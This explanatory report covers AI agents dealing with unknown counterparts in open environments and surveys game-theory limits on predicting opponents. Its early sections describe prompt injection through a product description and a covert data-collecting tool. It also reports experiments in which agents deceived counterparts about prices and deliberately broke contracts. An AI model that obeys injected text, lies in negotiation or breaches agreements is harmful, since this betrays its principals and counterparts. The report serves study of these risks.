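# How AI agents behave when they meet strangers: open environments compared with closed laboratory tests

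## Closed and open settings for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment account, reads the result and plans again. Developers mostly test agents in closed settings, where one party chooses every participant, goal and rule and can start over when something goes wrong. Some of those agents then operate in open settings, which other parties can enter without a common authority vouching for them. Agents can behave differently in the two settings, and it is unclear how well a closed test predicts an open encounter.

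In a closed setting, an agent that buys coffee for a chain of cafés might deal with three supplier agents that its own developers wrote, each with a price list, a stock level and instructions for haggling. In an open setting, it would search the web and deal with whoever answers. According to *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary of research for the Australian AI Safety Institute, it might meet another company's sales agent, a bot that sets prices or a program built to do harm. No shared rules bind the two sides, and the buyer cannot check whom it is dealing with.

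Some elements of open settings are already in commercial use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the research that Solomon summarises, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate within set limits with Walmart's suppliers, who are still represented by humans. It also notes that since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard. In September, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

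### What changes between the two situations

The café chain is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Any other agent or person the agent deals with is a counterpart. A stranger is a counterpart whose goals, abilities and strategy neither the agent nor its designers knew in advance. The three test suppliers are counterparts but not strangers, because the same developers wrote their instructions.

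The most visible difference is who takes part. The test has the same four participants throughout, while sellers on the web come and go. The participants' goals also come from different sources. In the test, a supplier agent holds out for a high price only because the buyer's own developers told it to, and they can tell it to stop, whereas a seller on the web acts for its own principal.

The range of possible strategies is also wider in open settings. The developers know roughly which moves their supplier agents can make, even if a language model sometimes surprises them, but nobody has such a list for the web. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a "product comparison" tool in a public directory and starts using it. In their example, the tool skews its comparisons or secretly collects the data that passes through it, and the seller does not need to haggle.

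Mistakes are also harder to undo in open settings. If an agent wrongly orders eighty crates in a closed test, someone restarts the program. Once a real order has reached another organisation, the buyer cannot reverse it alone. It needs the seller's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

In a closed test, a configuration file specifies each agent's identity. On the web, an agent may be unable to establish who the other party represents, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues write that technical standards for agent credentials exist, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The closest precedent they find is Let's Encrypt, the free service that made certificates for secure websites nearly universal.

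Researchers have disagreed about which of these differences makes a system open. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, base the distinction on whether agents enter and leave. In a closed system, the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, ignore entry and exit and call a system open if outsiders do not know how its members work inside, the members need not share any notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Their definition fits the problem of strangers better. Robots in a warehouse are not strangers to each other if one company programmed them all, even if the warehouse swaps them every hour.

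### Three kinds of stranger

The risks of meeting a stranger depend largely on how the stranger's goals relate to the agent's own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts interactions by whether the parties' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. It uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same objective fail to work together, and "conflict" for cases where agents with partly clashing objectives fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none.

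Some strangers have a different but compatible goal. A wholesaler's scheduling agent that has to fill delivery vans has no reason to harm the café chain, so the danger is misunderstanding. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a record that lists coffee, quantity 18, and delivery date 03-07-2026. One agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the other reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent has lied or detected an error.

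Hammond and colleagues simulated driving with two models, one trained on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to prevent many such failures, but it will help less when agents have no time to communicate.

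Other strangers have a conflicting goal. The seller gains from a high price and the café chain from a low one, but both do better with a deal than without. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes the interaction mixed-motive. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are like this. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language-model agents bargained by text. One seller, whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29, offered the goods at $1.95 as a "fair price". Across the experiments, the better-informed agents were systematically dishonest and the less-informed ones mildly credulous, although the dishonesty did not produce better bargains.

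Agents can also be difficult trading partners after they agree to a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that customer and supplier agents often broke their contracts with cooperative counterparts. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. Such an agent would be a difficult counterpart for a café chain, but it pursues its own advantage and has nothing to gain from ruining the chain.

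An adversarial counterpart gains by making the agent fail or act against its principal. For example, no deal with a fake shop that collects card details can benefit both sides. One common method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A product description might contain a line telling visiting agents to send their payment details to a certain address. An adaptive attacker also watches how the agent responds and changes its approach.

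Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterpart in an open environment may be adversarial, since good behaviour proves little when an adversary can fake it. This rule is hard to fault as a way to limit damage, but applying it to every exchange has serious drawbacks. They acknowledge one of them, which is that an agent with a tightly restricted scope is far less general-purpose.

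The coffee-buying agent needs to respond differently to each seller, and the wrong response can do harm. With the wholesaler, it should share more information and ask more questions to clear up a misread date. Treating every question as an attempt to extract information makes that kind of mistake more likely. With the hard-bargaining seller, it should withhold its top price and check the seller's claims, but if it walks away, the cafés will have no coffee. It should walk away from the fake shop, because every further message gives the shop another chance to slip in an instruction.

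Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player can adopt a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Preparing for the worst is therefore a sound plan in such games. Games with shared interests often have many good but incompatible solutions, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and preparing for the worst does not help a player choose the same one as its partner.

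Recognising which strangers to trust is also not enough for an agent to do well. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes repeated negotiations among several language-model agents, including a covert adversary. The agents judged trust accurately enough to distinguish the adversary from the cooperative parties, but without guidance on how to use those judgements, they did not do significantly better than agents that ignored trust.

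### Three tiers of governance

How often an agent meets strangers depends on where its principal deploys it. The Reid report, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers. The tiers differ in the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | The coffee buyer's case |
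|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Provenance: the organisation knows each agent directly | Supplier agents that its own developers wrote |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by mutual agreement or through a mediator such as a marketplace | Mediation: the shared framework binds its members | A wholesaler's agent under a standing agreement |
| Open environments | No central authority, though participants may adopt shared standards | Verification where it is possible, otherwise none | Whoever answers on the web |

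Singular governance corresponds to the closed setting, and the open environment to the open setting. Federated governance lies between them, with common rules but separately built agents. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by deciding to deploy there, but their own warning about customer service complicates this. A company may build a service agent for human customers and regard the whole system as its own. If a customer then sends an agent to talk to it instead, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern and may not know about.

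The tiers differ most in how much an organisation can see of the counterpart agent. Within a federation, the coffee buyer's developers cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the wholesaler's agent, and each organisation's logs cover only its own systems. An organisation can see even less in an open environment, where nobody can establish the counterpart's identity, capability, conventions or intent beforehand, and nobody vouches for it.

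Opacity undermines testing. Under singular governance, developers can simulate every counterpart with full knowledge of how it works. In a federation, they have to imitate the other members' agents or persuade those members to test jointly. In an open environment, the set of possible counterparts is unlimited and keeps changing. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a few other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for the same slots with new strategies. The evaluation was sound when it was run, but it has since lost validity, the degree to which a result predicts behaviour in deployment.

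### Openness as a matter of degree

Few real systems are fully closed or fully open. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives the example of a server that sends personalised information to its clients. Each new client requires a change to the distribution lists, so even this system is not perfectly open. It therefore makes sense to measure the degree of openness. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that must cope with changing teams and tasks, distinguishes three forms of openness. Agent openness means that agents join or leave, task openness means that tasks appear or disappear, and frame openness means that the agents' goals, preferences or capabilities change.

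A laboratory test can be open in one way and closed in the others. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with tracks of this kind. The ride-sharing track is open only in its tasks, as new passengers keep appearing. The cybersecurity track is open only in its agents, as defenders face a changing team of attackers. A bonus firefighting track is open in all three ways, so even the range of an agent's equipment varies. The 2026 contest drew a single final entry, for ride-sharing, which recalculated its routes whenever a passenger appeared. It completed an average of 13.6 trips per episode, against 15.4 for the best of the organisers' simple comparison rules. This result is useful for understanding how agents adapt to new tasks, but has little bearing on how they behave with strangers. The cybersecurity track would not have added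 much on that question, because its attackers follow preset heuristics.

Experiments on strangers usually make the setting more open by making the partner less familiar. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, so the partner is entirely familiar. Cross-play pairs agents that were built or trained separately. A held-out partner is one the experimenters kept out of training to imitate a meeting with a stranger. In a mixed population, the agents run on different underlying models. In all of these arrangements, an experimenter still selects the participants and can reset them. This control makes the arrangements imperfect imitations of the open web, but it is useful because it lets the experimenter change only the partner.

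Tests of AI agents seldom go beyond closed settings. Nearly all the work that Albrecht and Stone surveyed in 2017 assumed closed systems. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 44 evaluation and benchmark works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. Forty-two fixed the set of agents in advance, and the other two let agents create a limited number of new agents under one administrator.

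Evidence about how AI agents behave with strangers has to come from several kinds of research. Game theory provides guarantees and impossibility results, which apply only where their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can isolate causes, but Yang and colleagues caution that a failure in a benchmark does not show how common the failure is in deployed systems. Live trials add real people and tools but give researchers less control. Researchers can also observe agents on open platforms, such as social networks for agents, and in long-running projects like the AI Village, where 27 agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. These observations can reveal behaviour that no experimenter thought to test, but they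 are much weaker evidence of what caused it.

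## Why an unknown opponent cannot be fully predicted

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide. Its strongest guarantee against strangers applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player can pick each throw at random with equal probability. Against an opponent that always throws rock, this player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third. The same holds against an opponent that has recorded the player's last thousand throws, because random throws contain no pattern to exploit. The player therefore averages zero against any opponent.

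To find a minimax strategy, a player works out the worst average result that any opponent could force against each available strategy, including random mixtures, then picks the strategy whose worst result is best. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, call that result the security value, the largest reward a player can guarantee whatever its opponents do.

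Playing safe can mean winning less, even in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always throws rock, a random player averages zero, while a player who always threw paper would win every round. Powers and Shoham (2005), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that the winners of the game's several international tournaments are the players who best exploit others' departures from random play without being exploited in turn. To exploit an opponent, a player has to predict them and give up the guarantee of random play, at least for a while. In a game as large as Go, programs can only approximate the safe minimax strategy.

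### Games with shared or mixed interests

Every game of this kind has a security value, the highest average score a player can guarantee whatever the others do. Outside zero-sum games, it can be far below what the players could achieve together. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Tossing a coin to choose a side gives the best guarantee against every possible stranger, because a stranger who wanted a crash could defeat any fixed choice. But the coin guarantees an average score of only one half, with a crash in half of all meetings. Real drivers do much better by assuming that the other driver also wants to avoid a crash.

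Two groups of drivers can follow different conventions, one always keeping left and the other always keeping right. Drivers within each group never crash into each other, but they crash every time they meet someone from the other group. Neither group could discover this problem from its own accident records. Likewise, a developer who tests an agent only in self-play cannot discover that its conventions conflict with a stranger's.

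Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. An agent can know all of a game's equilibria without knowing which one a stranger has adopted. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) points out that an agent may therefore fail if it simply plays its half of an optimal joint solution.

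The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects is guaranteed at least 1 point per round, so the security value of 100 rounds is 100 points. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 300 each. With more than two players, the guarantee can be even weaker because the others may coordinate against one of them, as in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances among seven players.

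### A test that cannot be undone

If the guarantee is worth so little, an agent might try to find out what kind of stranger it has met. But in some games, finding out destroys the opportunity the agent was looking for.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one of two strangers. One cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever, while the other always cooperates. The two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so even after 99 rounds of cooperation, the agent can learn which one it is facing only by defecting.

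Once the agent has defected, its best plan against either stranger is to keep defecting. If it defects from round one, it earns 5 points per round against the unconditional cooperator, or 500 in total. It earns 104 against the grim stranger, with 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the remaining 99. An agent that never defects earns 300 against either.

| Round of the first defection | Total from the grim stranger | Total from the unconditional cooperator |
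|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 500 |
| 50 | 202 | 402 |
| 100 | 302 | 302 |
| Never | 300 | 300 |

Each round that the agent delays its test gains it 2 points against the grim stranger and loses it 2 against the unconditional cooperator, so its two possible totals add up to 604 whichever round it chooses. An agent that knew the stranger's type from the start could earn 302 points against the grim stranger and 500 against the cooperator. Those add up to 802, which is 198 more than the agent can reach by changing when it tests.

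The right choice depends on the odds that the agent assigned before the game. If it thinks the unconditional cooperator is the more likely of the two, it does best on average by defecting at once. If it thinks the grim stranger is more likely, it should wait until the last round, when the answer is almost useless. (In practice it may not know which round is the last, and it may have other reasons not to exploit a generous partner, such as its reputation.)

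Powers and Shoham (2005), in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, use the same pair of strangers to show that no learning strategy can get the best possible result against both. In their version, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5. The result holds regardless of the learner's intelligence or computing power, because the learner has to defect once to tell the two strangers apart, and after that the grim one will never cooperate again.

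Exploration can have irreversible consequences even when both sides want exactly the same thing. In an example from Loftin and Oliehoek, Alice can choose between two actions, and her partner Bob has a matching reply to each. A match scores 2, a mismatch scores 0, and Bob also has a safe third option that always scores 1. One version of Bob expects Alice's first action and switches permanently to the safe option if she ever takes the second. Another version expects the opposite. Alice doesn't know which version she faces, so she can only guess in the first round, and she scores an average of 1.5 instead of 2. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that permanent grudges look unrealistic between cooperating parties, but find it reasonable to imagine a partner that falls back on a safe routine when the other side behaves unexpectedly.

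In a closed setting, a researcher can let the agent defect, record what happens, then reset the stranger and try cooperation. An agent in an open setting gets one run with each stranger. Powers and Shoham point out that if the stranger's behaviour can depend in any way on everything that has happened so far, the agent can learn nothing about it within a single repeated game, because it sees each history only once.

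### Learning from the opponent's moves

An agent can watch a stranger instead of running risky tests, but no method of prediction works against every opponent. Nachbar's 1996 draft of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* gives a simple argument for this in a footnote. For any rule that turns the history of play into a forecast, such as "left with probability 0.7", there is an opponent that goes right whenever the rule gives left more than an even chance, and left otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. A stranger would need to know the rule to do this on purpose, which is possible if it can run its own copy of the agent.

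Prediction therefore has to start from some assumption about who the opponent might be. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) models players who repeat a game infinitely often. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) and chooses the strategy that maximises its own expected payoff. The paper proves that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually learn to predict future play, and their behaviour comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

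Players can satisfy the condition by each giving the opponent's true strategy some positive probability, however small. Economists call this a "grain of truth". For example, an agent might assign a 1% chance that a stranger always cooperates and a 99% chance that it chooses its move by tossing a fair coin every round. Each cooperative move doubles the odds that the stranger always cooperates. After seven such moves the agent thinks this slightly more likely than coin-tossing, and after fourteen it is more than 99% sure. If the agent had started with a probability of zero, no evidence would have raised it.

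The theorem covers only what happens in actual play. An agent that always cooperates with the grim stranger will correctly predict cooperation in every round, but may never learn how the stranger would have responded to a defection. Nachbar notes that players can accurately predict the path of play while holding false beliefs about what would happen off that path. Even if a stranger has always behaved predictably, its record is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to an unusual request or a mistake.

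Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not ensure even approximate equilibrium play in games that are long but finite, and an encounter between a buying agent and a seller might last only a dozen messages.

### Why both sides cannot easily have the right beliefs

The more serious difficulty is that both players' beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Nachbar (1997) proved that in many infinitely repeated games, players who optimise against suitably broad beliefs will each choose a strategy the other had ruled out.

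The game of matching pennies illustrates the mechanism. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player considers three possibilities: the opponent always shows heads, always shows tails, or chooses at random with equal odds. Either player could learn to predict an opponent of any of these types. But an optimising player will want to use what it learns. One best reply is to show either side in the first round, see what the opponent shows, and from then on always show the side that would beat it. That strategy is not among the three the opponent considered possible.

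Adding more strategies to the list does not solve the problem. A player who can predict a richer set of opponents needs a more complicated strategy to exploit its predictions, and that strategy falls outside the richer set. If the players consider enough strategies to include the best replies, they lose the ability to predict. Nachbar's theorem applies to sets of strategies that are neutral. Roughly, this means that a set is defined by the same criteria for both players, does not depend on the payoffs, and includes trivial variants of its strategies. The theorem also requires that neither player have a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. For some games the proof also requires impatient players, but for others, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it works at any level of patience.

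Players whose interests fully align can get stuck in the same way. Nachbar's draft changes the payoffs so that both players win when the coins match, which makes the game equivalent to the two drivers choosing a side. If they hold the same three beliefs as before and fail to match in the first round, each switches to what the other just played, and they fail again. Each has now seen the other show both heads and tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so each concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a coin-tosser, so neither player has a reason to change, and they can keep failing to match forever.

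Nachbar acknowledges that real players might talk to each other, but leaves communication out to study what repeated play can achieve alone. Agents built on language models can talk, and older programs have also used messages to coordinate. S#, an algorithm described in *Cooperating with machines* (2018), proposes a joint action before a round, or in longer games sends a phrase such as "Let's cooperate" and relies on its partner to work out the details. Such a message could help the two drivers coordinate, but it would help less in matching pennies, where each side gains from misleading the other.

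Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, later extended the impossibility result to a large class of repeated games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Prediction therefore seems more likely to succeed when the parties mainly need to agree on a convention than when each gains by surprising the other.

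### Rational opponents with private preferences

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that, in one kind of game, giving the players better beliefs does not solve the problem Nachbar raised. Its result holds for all beliefs and all learning rules based on observed actions.

In one example, players A and B play matching pennies once a day, with snacks as prizes. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which of them showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, and each tries to predict the probability that the other will show heads.

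Suppose A sees a pattern in B's play and expects tails. A, being rational, will certainly show tails. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a strictly rational player does that only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. In an example from Foster and Young, B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. For B to choose at random, its payoffs for the four outcomes would have to make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. If the players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of such an exact balance is zero, even across all the predictions B might ever make.

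This version of the argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's main contribution is a longer proof that covers players who care about the future. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions, and add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player knows only its own payoffs. A player can make occasional errors and still count as having learned, as long as the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero over time. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other.

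The players in this theorem fail to predict each other because both are rational and both are trying to predict. That makes the theorem more striking than an argument that relies on a contrived opponent who always does the opposite of what is predicted. But the main result covers only a narrow class of conflicts, and it assumes perfect rationality, meaning that a player never randomises if one action is better by even a billionth of a point. For any other finite game, Foster and Young show only that prediction fails with some positive, possibly small, probability when the payoffs vary according to a bell curve.

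A player who cannot predict an opponent does not necessarily do badly. In the slightly altered matching pennies game, a player can still toss a coin and be sure of an average payoff close to zero. An outside observer may also see regularities that the players cannot use. Foster and Young point out that under some learning rules, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails settle at their equilibrium values even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move. An evaluator could therefore get reliable averages from logs of many encounters, even if individual encounters remain unpredictable.

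### Partners that keep adapting

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that an agent can fail to learn to work with a partner that adapts, even if the partner is cooperative, has no reason to surprise the agent, and is willing to forgive mistakes.

Many learning methods use regret to measure performance. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it could have earned with the best fixed strategy. The usual calculation assumes the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. This assumption fails badly against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Under the assumption, defection always looks better, but an agent that always defects earns 104 points in the 100-round game, while one that always cooperates earns 300. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore use a stricter measure, which compares the agent's long-run average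 with what it would have earned if it had followed the better strategy from the start and the partner had reacted to it.

The setup also assumes that Bob holds no permanent grudges. He is "open-ended", which means that if Alice commits to one action from any point onwards, her long-run average payoff will reach the same level regardless of what she did before. Alice also knows the payoffs and only has to learn how Bob behaves.

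The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions and score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If Alice's learning method eventually settles on one action, Bob can act at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her only when she plays the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps acting at random. She matches him about once in N rounds and never discovers the action that would have matched every time.

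If Alice instead never stops exploring, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with each action before trying another. He acts at random until she has probably moved on, and matches her action only if she stays longer. She could have reached perfect coordination by keeping to any one action, but she always switches too early. Bob can lengthen the required wait as the game goes on, so waiting for any fixed length of time does not help her.

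A method may also combine both habits, for example by deciding at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek show that for any learning method at all, there is some open-ended Bob against whom Alice's average falls short of the best available by at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where N is at least 3 and δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With ten actions this is roughly 0.32 points per round, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of actions grows, the guaranteed shortfall approaches one half.

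Some of the trouble Bob causes also arises with ordinary partners. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, a player assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue and chooses the best reply to them. If two fictitious players on the road have both kept left for 1,000 days and one of them moves to the right, the other will stay on the left until the right-hand days outnumber the left-hand ones, which takes 1,001 days. An agent that tried the right-hand side for a month would conclude that this partner never adapts. The guarantees for several earlier algorithms assume that a strategy's value becomes clear within a bounded trial period, and fictitious play violates that assumption. Unlike the specially built Bob, however, fictitious play does not defeat every learner.

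The theorem also assumes an unusually powerful Bob, designed for Alice's learning method with complete knowledge of it. When Alice's method might not settle, Bob may need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some computable method could succeed against all computable open-ended partners. They propose assuming instead that a partner adapts only when its beliefs give it reason to. For example, a Bob who was certain that Alice would always take the same action would have no reason to prepare a complicated punishment for other actions. They did not yet have a learning algorithm with guarantees under that assumption.

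### Worst cases and typical strangers

Most of these results show that for every agent, there is a stranger against whom it fails. This is a much weaker claim than that every agent fails against most strangers. Nachbar writes that the result does not show that failure "must occur or even that failure is likely", only that nobody can rule it out. Estimating the likelihood would require an objective probability distribution over opponents, which Nachbar deliberately leaves out of the model.

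No theorem can supply that distribution of counterparts for an open setting, because it depends on who builds agents, who deploys them and what they gain. If most counterparts come from a few developers who train them to be helpful, an agent with simple expectations might do well with nearly all of them. But if an attacker can study the agent and build a counterpart tailored to it, the worst case matters much more, because the attacker is searching for the stranger that the theorems prove exists.

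The theorems also describe more orderly encounters than most real ones. The players usually have a fixed list of actions, see every move and repeat the same game forever. An agent buying something on the web may misunderstand what game it is in or fail to notice that the other party has changed. Dropping these assumptions generally makes prediction harder, though real agents can also talk, make contracts or leave, which the models don't allow.

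### Aiming at a class of opponents and keeping a floor

No agent can do well against every opponent, so its designers have to decide which opponents it should do well against. Powers and colleagues write that one "cannot learn effectively against arbitrarily complex and strange opponents". They advise making an informed guess about the class of opponents the agent is likely to meet, optimising for that class, and protecting the agent in case the guess is wrong.

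Powers and Shoham turned this into three requirements for a learning algorithm in a repeated two-player game:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in the chosen class, the algorithm's average payoff comes close to the best that anyone could achieve against that opponent.
- Compatibility: when it plays a copy of itself, it earns about as much as in some equilibrium that is not worse for everyone than another equilibrium.
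- Safety: against any opponent whatsoever, its average comes close to the security value or exceeds it.

The algorithm must meet these standards with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds. How useful the requirements are depends on the target class, which the designers choose.

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targets stationary opponents, which draw their moves from the same distribution every round. It starts by trying to bully the opponent, committing to a strategy whose best reply benefits the algorithm, and also spends some time exploring. If the opponent looks stationary, the algorithm switches to the best reply. If not, it continues bullying if that has worked, and otherwise keeps replying to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security value, it returns to the minimax strategy for a while. In a tournament of eleven algorithms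 across many types of game, it earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew all eleven entrants.

A stationary opponent never reacts to anything, so the class excludes most interesting strangers. Powers and Shoham's second paper extends it to opponents that react to the last k rounds, which includes tit-for-tat, but the agent then has to explore for longer. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so an opponent that remembers ten rounds could respond differently to more than a million recent histories. To be sure of the best reply, an agent may have to sample a great many of them, which would take longer than most strangers will wait.

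Powers and Shoham offer two ways to deal with opponents like the grim stranger, which causes trouble despite its short memory. The first is to exclude them from the class of opponents, for instance by requiring that opponents react only to the agent's moves. This rules out the grim stranger, which keeps defecting because it defected in the previous round. The second is to require only that the agent do as well as possible after an arbitrary opening. An agent that provokes the grim stranger in round one and then earns 1 point per round forever would meet this standard. That may be a fair way to grade a learner, but the agent's principal still loses the gains from cooperation.

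Their second algorithm, Manipulator, had the best results in nearly every type of game tested. It did noticeably worse in the most adversarial games, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where it could find no deal that benefited both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program called Godfather beat it by waiting longer for opponents to give in. The same persistence hurt Godfather's results in games where it needed to adapt.

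If the designers guess the class of opponents wrongly, the agent is guaranteed only the minimum score set by the safety requirement. How good that minimum is depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, no player can expect to do better against a perfect opponent. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, the minimum is 100 points, a third of what the agent could have earned by cooperating with either of the two strangers.

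## When cooperation between strangers can last

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperation can therefore last only if defecting leaves the defector worse off later.

### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose both players behave like the grim stranger and never forgive a defection. After every round there is a fixed chance, d, that they play another. A player who defects gains 2 points once, by earning 5 instead of 3, and then loses 2 points in every later round, by earning 1 instead of 3. The average number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so defection does not pay if

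2 ≤ 2 × d/(1 − d)

This holds when d is at least one half. In general, the threshold is the one-off gain from defecting divided by the difference between the defector's first payoff and its later ones. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If d is 0.9, a cooperator expects 30 points in total and a defector expects 14. If d is 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25.

The players must also be unsure when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, because there is no later cooperation to protect, and so on back to the first round.

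Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect still have no reason to change. In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) studied how cooperation might begin, using a model of pairs who may meet again and a computer tournament. They found that strategies based on reciprocity can get started in an uncooperative population, do well among many other strategies and resist invasion once established.

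With these payoffs, a threshold of one half means that the players must expect at least one more meeting with each other. A fixed pair can satisfy this easily, but it is much harder in a crowd. If 101 agents meet in random pairs and each remembers how every other agent has treated it, any two of them meet once in 100 rounds on average. One partner's threat then deters an agent only if the agent expects to stay in the market for at least 100 more rounds. A café chain's buying agent that uses a web shop once and never returns falls far short of this requirement.

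### Punishment by the whole population

Cooperation can last even when the same players rarely meet, if players who have never met a defector punish it too. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that this can work even when players know only their own experience and cannot identify their partners. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who defects, or whose partner defects, then defects against every later partner. Most of the players punished this way are innocent, but they defect in turn until the punishment reaches the player who defected first. Two players are defecting after the first defection, and that number can at most double each round, so in a population of 1,000 defection takes at least ten rounds, including the first, to reach everyone.

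A sufficiently patient player will not start this process, but a player who has just suffered a defection may not want to continue it, because early on almost everyone else is still cooperating and the victim can slow the collapse by cooperating too. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that, under Kandori's condition for victims to carry out the threat, players must be patient and must lose enough by cooperating with a defector. As the population grows, that loss has to become implausibly large, and in the game above it is only 1 point.

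*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed this condition by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it exceeds a cut-off, everyone goes back to cooperating. This gives victims less reason to avoid punishing, because cooperation may return soon whatever they do. For any population size and any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, some cut-off both deters the first defection and makes victims willing to punish, provided the players are patient enough. Ellison also showed that players can do without the public number by treating the rounds as several separate games. With ten such games, a defection in round 1 affects only rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on.

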